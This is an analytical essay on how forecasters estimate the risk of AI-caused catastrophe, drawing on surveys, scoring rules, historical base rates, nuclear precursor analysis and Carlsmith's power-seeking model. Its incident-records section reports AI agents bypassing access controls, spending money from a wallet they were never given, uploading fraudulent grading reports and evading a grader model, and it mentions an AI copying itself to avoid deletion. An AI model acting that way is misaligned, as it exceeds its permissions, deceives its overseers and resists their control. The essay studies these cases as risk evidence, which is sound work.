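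Other estimates are conditional, which makes them harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if governments neither regulate AI nor arrange a slowdown. Williams's estimate for the world he actually expects might well be lower than Irving's.

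Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20%. He said in a CNN interview that people who give such figures, himself included, are only making "a wild guess" from gut feeling.

A collection like this is no substitute for a survey, because reporters seek out people with striking views and sceptics often decline to give a number. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing such figures directly, and marks the estimates that come from people who lead AI companies. Less famous forecasters, on the prediction platform Metaculus, were less worried. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives their March 2026 estimate of the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

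In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts. Part of their disagreement came from how much exposure they had had to the main ideas of AI safety, according to the summary in *The Economics of p(doom)*. That could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry seek them out.

### How wording and averaging change the number

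The largest effect of wording appeared in the 2022 tournament's companion survey of 912 college graduates. When the institute asked for percentages, the median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it first gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

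titotal attributes this mainly to anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever number comes to mind first. People asked for a percentage think of numbers between 1 and 100, and people who have just read about lightning think of very long odds. At least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and possibly both are. The respondents were not specialists, and experts may be steadier. But AI researchers' answers also moved with the question. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the share of researchers in the 2023 survey who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was anywhere from 37.8% to 51.4%.

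Forecasters' answers can also be mistaken for ordinary probabilities. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had asked its expert panel to predict a judgement that people would make later, but in its first report it treated the answers as ordinary probabilities. It revised the report after critics found the error.

Once the answers are in, someone has to combine them. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published three members' probabilities for an accidental biological or chemical disaster: 10%, 2% and 0.8%. The mean is 4.3% and the median is 2%. Samotsvety gave 2.6%, which matches the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate that, an analyst turns each probability into odds (10% is 1 to 9, 2% is 1 to 49, 0.8% is 1 to 124), multiplies them and takes the cube root:

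(1/9 × 1/49 × 1/124)^(1/3) ≈ 1/38

Odds of 1 to 38 are a probability of about 2.6%. Now suppose the most optimistic forecaster had said 0.0008%, a thousand times less:

| Way of averaging | 10%, 2%, 0.8% | 10%, 2%, 0.0008% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Median | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 0.26% |

The mean hardly changes, because it depends mostly on the largest answer. The geometric mean falls tenfold, and it would have fallen to zero if the third forecaster had said zero, whatever the other two said. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 7 of 163 tournament forecasters did put the risk of AI extinction at exactly zero.

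Taking the mean makes sense if one of the three estimates is right but there is no way to tell which. The median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, high or low. In the AI Impacts survey, the same set of answers gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, more than three times as high.

### Scoring a forecaster

When people disagree this much, it would help to know whose judgement to trust. Forecasters usually settle this by scoring forecasts against outcomes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

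If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and it rains, the Brier penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.8 = −0.22. If it stays dry, the penalty is 0.8² = 0.64 and the score is ln 0.2 = −1.61. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

Rare events make it much harder to tell which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 1%. Each time the event fails to happen, the first forecaster's logarithmic score is better by 0.009. When it does happen, on average once in a thousand times, the second forecaster's score is better by 2.3, enough to cancel about 250 of the first forecaster's gains.

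Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G predict two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F reports them exactly, but G never goes below 1%, and so says 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that F's record looks better? Writing ε for G's floor of 0.01, the calculation goes like this:

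- F and G differ only on events less likely than ε, which are one in a hundred.
- On those events, F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is roughly of size ε. Over all events it is therefore roughly ε × ε = ε², or 0.0001.
- Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. After N forecasts, the average score is still uncertain by about √(0.1/N).
- For that uncertainty to become smaller than ε², N has to be around 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million.

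With the Brier score, F's overall advantage is only about ε³, so N has to be around 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion when ε is 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

These numbers depend heavily on the set-up, however. If F and G answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and the luck on those questions would cancel out. By a similar calculation, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand forecasts would be enough. G would predict ten events in a thousand but only about five would occur, which would already be a reason to suspect G's forecasts.

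A prediction platform could not collect a thousand questions about technologies that might end humanity, though it could conceivably collect that many about rare events such as storms, bank failures and coups. Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that an excellent record of forecasting elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year. This is a better objection than the one about the hundred million forecasts, because no amount of scoring would overcome it.

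Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who go into AI research already tend to believe that AI will transform the world, and people drawn to forecasting overlap with a community concerned about extinction. The logarithmic score also encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster will report the high end of a range.

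That last inference goes too far. As their footnote says, the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. A person who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should report about 5%. That is also the right probability for that person to use in a decision, even though it may look inflated. The selection effects are more plausible, though biases can also run in the other direction. titotal mentions normalcy bias, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present.

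The tournament could not wait until 2100 to pay its winners, so it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked for some questions about Covid-19 policy, but the tournament's medians are now public, and participants in a future round could copy them. The estimates would then converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

### The case for giving a number anyway

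Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a probability still act on one. A government that leaves AI unrestricted, for example, is treating the risk as low enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the danger is negligible, and the same reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the danger is high.

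They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it only determines who has to produce the evidence, not how large the risk is. People who would bear the harm could argue that the burden belongs on the other side.

Stating a probability can also reveal disagreements that a verbal description would hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But without the number, her listeners would not have known how much risk she meant by optimism.

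A published probability also makes its author accountable, at least when events can prove it wrong. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Governments had no useful base rate for that war either, and had to rely on judgement in decisions about embassies, sanctions and weapons. The example supports using judgement about unusual events, but it gives less support to any particular figure for AI extinction, because the forecasters on Ukraine could follow troop movements and found out within weeks whether they were right.

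In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of national security professionals thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the highest level they would accept in pursuing American leadership in AI. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but objects that a single probability mixes up how likely an event is with how little the expert knows.

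### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor have no quarrel with forecasts of AI milestones, because those come true or fail soon enough to show who is good at them. The 2022 tournament included some. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions to have known answers. Several were about AI progress, including four benchmarks: three concerned scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what actually occurred:

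| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is only limited evidence that the experts' higher extinction estimates deserve more trust, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, making them closer to one surprise than to four. The experts also expected too much of other technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, against $4.50 from the superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. They may have done better on AI partly because they expect technology in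 general to move fast.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

An extinction forecast depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to advance and what they expect very capable AI to do. The resolved questions test only expectations about the speed of progress. Those expectations matter because, in the 2026 panel, the median expert's risk estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five would give about 2%, not far below the experts' original 3%. But the experts would have to raise their figure too, since AI progress had also surprised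 them.

Both groups have raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares their answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026 on a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20, narrowing the gap between them. Both groups may still be expecting too little. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

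More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The extinction forecasts will remain almost untested even in 2100. If humanity is still here, the experts will have given that outcome 97% and the superforecasters 99.62%, so this one observation will do little to show which group forecast better.

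## Can past events supply a base rate for AI catastrophe?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so a sceptic will ask how the probability was estimated. A count of past cases would be the most persuasive basis, but no AI catastrophe has happened. An analyst therefore has to count other events and argue that AI resembles them.

Forecasters often estimate the probability of an unusual event by placing it in a broader class of past events. In 2015, no country had ever left the eurozone. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who suggested that a Greek exit could be classified as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. Each class has a different history and so gives a different base rate. The difficulty of choosing among them is known as the reference class problem.

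### Mammoths, inventions and asteroids

The most thorough attempt to find a class for AI is probably that of Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, from 2023. He looked for sets of past cases to which the arrival of AI more capable than people might belong. From each he estimated the chance that such AI would cause human extinction within 50 years:

| Past cases | What he measured | Weighted average |
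|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species that died out as a result | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Cars, drugs and meat | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI incidents so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

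The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, because most arguments about dangerous AI are about intelligence. If a more intelligent agent tends to take resources from everyone else, that should have happened among animals too. And when humans spread across the world, about half of all species of very large animals, such as mammoths, soon died out.

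But humans are only one intelligent species. There are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that has caused an extinction. Averaging over all eight lowers the 50% to about 6%, and averaging over the about 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. The estimate changes by a factor of 450 depending on which animals count as intelligent, even though the fossil evidence is the same.

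The class of inventions has a similar problem. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on how many harmless ones there have been. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption about unknown proportions, which gives an estimate of 1/(2n + 2) after n harmless cases. His 5% estimate corresponds to nine categories of threatening invention, and his 0.6% estimate to about 81 separate inventions. He also estimated how often an invention changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He got 18% when he counted only categories of invention that looked capable of it, and about 1% when he counted historic inventions in general. These last two figures bear on how much AI might change the world, but are little evidence of whether people would survive the change.

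Alleged extinction threats give the lowest estimate. Freitas-Groff suspects that this estimate is too low for AI, because an accident is unlikely to kill everyone, whereas a system pursuing a goal might. On the other hand, scientists have worked out how an asteroid could cause a mass extinction, while the case for AI is more speculative.

Across all the classes, his estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The ordinary mean is about 4% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, so the choice of average again changes the result more than a hundredfold. The tournament's medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts both fall within this range, so past events can't show which group is closer to the truth.

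### What a clean record proves

A simpler approach is to count the years in which AI has not caused a catastrophe. Suppose that the era of modern AI began ten years ago and that the chance of catastrophe has been the same, p, in every year. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. An analyst who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p that would make such a run of luck only 5% likely:

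(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

The record therefore rules out a yearly risk above about 26%, a level very few people have proposed. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. If people have had a billion conversations with AI and none led to catastrophe, the risk per conversation is below about three in a billion, again with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the next billion conversations would still produce about three catastrophes on average.

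The absence of a catastrophe so far is still some evidence that the risk is low. Someone might have thought ten years ago that the yearly risk was equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe had a 35% chance of happening if the risk was 10%, and a 99% chance if it was 0.1%. That person should now think 0.1% is about three times as likely as 10%.

Much longer records give much stronger limits. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving for t years is

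P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of survival would have been 10%, and they think the true rate is probably below that too. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000.

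Survivorship bias could weaken these limits, because only a species that has survived can calculate them, however dangerous its past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, the few survivors would have had to develop science unusually early. In one of their examples, a species typically needs a million years to develop science but typically dies out after a thousand. The rare species that develop it in time would have a history of about 1,000 years, far shorter than humanity's 200,000. In that model, survivorship bias never weakens the limits by more than a factor of two. The bias could be severe only if science always took a fixed and very long time to appear, which they find implausible.

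This calculation does not cover AI, because human survival before AI existed is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. The calculation works for hazards that were present throughout those 200,000 years and have not become worse, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee about nuclear or biological war.

The ten-year record of modern AI has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the yearly risk has been changing, ten years without a catastrophe limit only its average over the decade. The systems of 2016 could not carry out long tasks by themselves. If the danger began with the agents of the past year, the relevant record is one year long, and the upper limit on the yearly risk, at 95% confidence, is 95%.

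### Extending the curve

Astronomers also lacked examples of the largest impacts. They filled the gap with a size-frequency distribution, a curve that gives the number of impacts above each size, which they extended from small impacts to larger ones. An analyst could try the same with AI. Suppose that the number of AI incidents per year with a loss above x dollars follows a power law:

N(x) = C × x^(−a)

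Here C sets the overall number of incidents and a sets how quickly they become rarer as the loss grows. Going from $1 million to $1 trillion multiplies the loss by a million. If a is 0.5, the frequency falls a thousandfold, and if a is 1, it falls a millionfold. Starting from an invented figure of 100 incidents a year above $1 million:

| Value of a | Above $1 million | Above $1 billion | Above $1 trillion |
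|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 a year | 3 a year | 1 in 10 years |
| 1 | 100 a year | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10,000 years |

Small errors in a therefore greatly change the estimated frequency of the largest events. With 100 incidents, the statistical margin on a is about 20% either way, so an estimate of 0.75 could reflect a true value of 0.6 or 0.9. Between those two values, the frequency of trillion-dollar events could differ by a factor of about 60. This assumes perfect data and a curve that keeps the same shape at every event size. When a is below 1, the largest events also account for most of the expected loss, so the total depends mainly on the part of the curve where there are no data.

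Extrapolating from past events can be unreliable even when there are many of them, as terrorism shows. titotal took a published analysis of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, in which death tolls followed a power law, and extrapolated the power law to a death toll equal to the entire human population. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next 50 years, a figure titotal advises against taking seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten and the extrapolation covers seven more, so a slight downward bend in the fitted line would make the answer a thousand times smaller. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven powers of ten that difference alone changes the result by a factor of more than ten billion.

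There is far less data on deaths from AI. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate a base rate from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures that goes back to 1982. He found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed anyone, and thought fewer than ten was a more reasonable count. He then fitted several standard curves to the data. Some gave a yearly chance of zero for an incident that kills eight billion people, and one gave a chance as high as 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and Freitas-Groff calls this reference class uninformative about extinction.

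More incidents would narrow the statistical margin, but there may be no true value of a. Asteroids of all sizes come from the same population and reach Earth under the same gravity, so it makes sense that their frequencies lie along a curve. AI failures have no such common origin. A driverless car that misreads a junction and an AI system that copies itself to avoid deletion are different kinds of event, and making cars safer would not make self-copying less likely. A catastrophe might come from a mechanism that has produced no small failures, because it needs abilities that earlier systems lacked.

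AI systems also keep changing while an analyst collects data on them. titotal expects that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI would give a very low probability of extinction, but that estimate would describe present technology, and people are worried about later systems.

### What the incident records contain

The curve also needs a common scale of severity, and recent cases show how hard that is to build. In October 2026 OpenAI added four cases to its public list of misbehaving agents, bringing the total to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of them. One model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, after repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it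 to finish a task, having decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A third, assigned to grade other models, tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

OpenAI labelled the hospital case "critical", although the harm may have been close to zero in dollars or deaths. The case worries people because the model identified a possible ethical problem and carried on, which a curve of financial losses would not show.

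Incident reporting is uneven too. In early September, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Later that month it published six cases and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

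Underreporting would do little harm if the same share of incidents went unreported at every size. Missing half of them, for example, would halve C and leave a unchanged. But large losses are harder to hide. Suppose the true value of a is 1, and that people report every incident above $1 billion but only a tenth of those above $1 million. An analyst using the reported figures would estimate a at about 0.67 and expect ten times too many trillion-dollar events. If companies instead kept their worst failures quiet, the analyst would expect too few.

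Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June 2026, and the company often took months to discover or disclose them. Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of three of the four June cases only in August or September. The cluster could mean that its models behaved worse in early summer, or that its staff examined those months more closely. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should help it find more cases, and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should reduce how many occur. Anyone comparing next year's total with this year's will have trouble separating the two effects. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted.

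These records are more useful as evidence of what can happen than as a source for a base rate. Before 2026, someone could reasonably have doubted that an AI agent would break through access controls for a research task, but the hospital case alone settled that question.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses can help us estimate the risk of accidents that have not happened yet. Beard and colleagues, who credit the idea to Gordon Woo, illustrate it with asteroids. If objects of a certain size hit Earth with a probability of 0.4% a year, there is a 67% chance that a whole century will pass without an impact. Someone who counted only impacts in such a century would estimate the risk as zero. But many more of these objects fly past. If we ignore the pull of Earth's gravity, about one in a hundred of those that come within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre will hit it. An astronomer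 who saw 40 come that close in a century would therefore expect 0.4 impacts per century, which matches the true rate.

Nuclear engineers do something similar, with a model of the power station in place of the geometry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that could have led to severe damage to the reactor core if more equipment had failed. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

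1. Power stations must report certain events to the NRC, such as a complicated emergency shutdown or the failure of a safety system.
2. Reviewers compare each report with a list of criteria and discard about 85% of them.
3. For the rest, analysts take a risk model of that particular power station, enter the failures that occurred, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.
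4. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The NRC reports the significant ones to Congress.

In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply and shut down, and its emergency generators started as intended. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) estimates a 4 in a million chance that this event would have led to core damage. The event was one of ten precursors that year.

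Over a long period, these probabilities form something like the asteroid curve. UCS's *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the results for 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005:

| Probability of core damage above | Number of events |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
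| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

The probabilities of these events add up to between about 0.4 and 3.6 expected core-damage accidents, depending on where each event falls within its band. The United States had one such accident in those years, at Three Mile Island. This is a weak test, because the NRC uses the same events to improve its models, but a method that was wrong by a factor of a hundred would have failed it.

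Weighting incidents by risk matters more than counting them. Between 2015 and 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A bare count, whether of 74 nuclear near misses or 19 AI incidents, therefore gives readers almost no idea of the danger.

An AI version would need compulsory reports with common criteria, a measure of how much the systems are used, and a defined accident to take the place of core damage. A regulator could arrange all of these, but modelling the path from an incident to a catastrophe would be harder. In the hospital case, an analyst would have to list every remaining safeguard between a model that would bypass access controls and a catastrophe, and estimate how likely each was to fail. If there were three, each with a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance of all three failing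 would be 1 in 1,000, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if one weakness could defeat them all at once.

An AI agent and the model that checks it may share weaknesses. OpenAI had another AI model grade the agent's work, and that grader did not consistently flag the behaviour. The NRC's analysts must also consider failures with a common cause, but they study machines whose design stays the same for decades, and they found no new ways for components to fail in the ten years to 2024. An AI company may replace its main model several times a year.

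The AI Incident Database and OpenAI's disclosures grade cases by severity, but they don't estimate how likely each one was to become a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues found AI risk modeling unsettled, so any such estimate would be controversial at present. As a more modest step, investigators could now record which safeguards each incident got past and which one finally stopped it. These records would not produce a yearly risk, but they would distinguish an agent that the first check caught from one that nobody noticed for three months.

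### Why start from a base rate at all?

Freitas-Groff argues that history is still worth using despite these scattered results, partly because starting from past cases has worked well where people could check the outcomes. Tetlock found that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that looking at similar cases is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the case at hand, if people do both with equal skill.

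Critics have two good replies. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that people cite a reference class to end a discussion, as if choosing one made further argument unnecessary. Others point out that two opponents can simply hit classes back and forth, a game known as "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff accepts that both things happen. He offers his figures as a place to begin, and recommends adjusting them by asking how strongly each new argument or piece of evidence favours one side:

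new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if AI were going to cause extinction than if it were not. To reach a probability of 10%, someone who starts from Freitas-Groff's higher average of 4% needs evidence with a strength of about 2.7, which a few decent arguments might supply, while someone who starts from his lower average of 0.03% needs a strength of about 370.

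This is a useful check on confident claims. To reach 90%, even someone who starts at the top of the range, 1 in 6, needs evidence that is 45 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A detailed scenario of how an AI might take over is rarely that strong, since people can write one whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Likewise, anyone who puts the risk at one in a million has to explain what evidence lowered it a hundredfold from the bottom of the range.

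As Freitas-Groff notes, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be about AI. Someone who gives most weight to asteroids and supernovae will be much calmer. These two people disagree about whether advanced AI would pursue its own goals at people's expense, which is a question about how such systems work.

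## Can a causal model of AI do the work that physics does for asteroids?

Nobody has watched an asteroid 140 m wide hit Earth, yet astronomers can work out how much energy it would release. A stony body of that size has a mass of about 3.7 billion kg. If it arrives at 20 km per second, its kinetic energy is

½ × 3.7 billion kg × (20,000 m/s)² ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁷ joules

or about 180 megatons of TNT. The formula also works for cricket balls and spacecraft, so astronomers can trust it for impacts far larger than any on record. They also get frequent chances to check the laws of motion behind their forecasts. In October 2008 they spotted a small asteroid, 2008 TC3, about 20 hours before it reached Earth, and calculated that it would enter the atmosphere over northern Sudan. It did, and searchers later collected pieces of it from the desert.

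The calculation becomes less reliable when analysts convert energy into deaths, as NASA's revised estimate of the tsunami risk showed. But that revision changed one late step in the calculation and left the earlier steps intact.

Known physical laws can also settle a question about a man-made hazard that has no track record. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues on the American atomic bomb project whether a nuclear explosion could set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Nobody had exploded a nuclear bomb, so there was no base rate. But the reaction could spread only if fusing nitrogen released more energy than the hot air lost as radiation. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that the losses would always be greater. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex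 and had little experimental support.

Nobody has an equivalent law for AI, which would take a description of a system and its surroundings and give the chance that the system acts against its operators. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difficulty by comparing AI with a power grid. An engineer can divide the grid into generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each fails, and combine the rates. Researchers can't yet divide a neural network into working parts this way, so most analysts model the events around the AI system and assign a probability to each.

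### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known risk model for loss of control comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Each probability is his own judgement and assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that plans, understands its strategic position and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
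| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways proves much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

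Carlsmith released the report in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence that people will build such AI can't explain the whole change, because the product would be only 9.9% even if the first two steps were certain. He must also have become more worried about how the systems would behave or whether people could contain them, or have given more weight to dangers outside the chain.

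A chain like this lets readers find the step they disagree with. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah describes filling in the six probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%, and attributed most of the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate to his greater optimism about remedies. He considered the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Shah and Carlsmith reached similar answers, but they used the same framework and may both have left out the same thing.

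Some critics think that the framework pushes the estimated risk down. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen rather than what must go right for humanity to reach lasting safety. Lifland compares this to the AI researcher Nate Soares's concern that the risk may be more naturally described as many alternative routes to disaster than as a single sequence. The choice can change the estimate greatly, even when none of the inputs looks extreme. Six steps to disaster with a 60% chance each give a risk of about 5%, while six requirements for safety with an 80% chance each give a 26% chance of meeting them all, and so a risk of 74%.

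In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepts that multi-step arguments can mislead, but replies that treating a claim as a single step can hide how many conditions it depends on. Both points are fair, and an analyst can address them by building the model in both directions. If the two versions give probabilities as far apart as 5% and 74%, at least one set of judgements is wrong.

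### Correlated steps and uncertain inputs

Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer when people judge each step in isolation. For example, suppose four steps all depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI. Each has a 90% chance of happening if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely would give each step 50%, and multiplying the four gives 6%. The correct answer is 33%, the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, because all four steps depend on the same unknown.

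Carlsmith avoids this error in principle by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. In practice, anyone estimating the fifth step has to imagine a world where the first four have already happened and work out what else would be true there. People may not adjust their estimates enough, which would make their final answer too low.

In *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, Froolow (2022) argued that uncertainty about the inputs should make people less worried. He collected different people's probabilities for Carlsmith's steps and multiplied randomly chosen combinations of them. Most combinations gave a low risk and a few gave a very high one. His summary figure, a geometric mean of odds, was about 1.6%.

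The four-step example shows where the reduction comes from. Suppose each step is instead equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance, independently of the others. The average risk over the 16 possible combinations is still 6%, as if every step had a 50% chance. But the median is only 0.8%, and the one combination in which all four steps are likely accounts for about two-thirds of the average. When inputs are independent, spreading them out around the same averages lowers the median and the geometric mean but doesn't change the ordinary mean. Expected deaths depend on the ordinary mean, so Froolow's lower figure is a poor guide to how much the risk matters. His simulation is more useful as a reason for research, because if most possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are extremely dangerous, it's very valuable to learn which kind we live in.

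### Nuclear power before and after 1975

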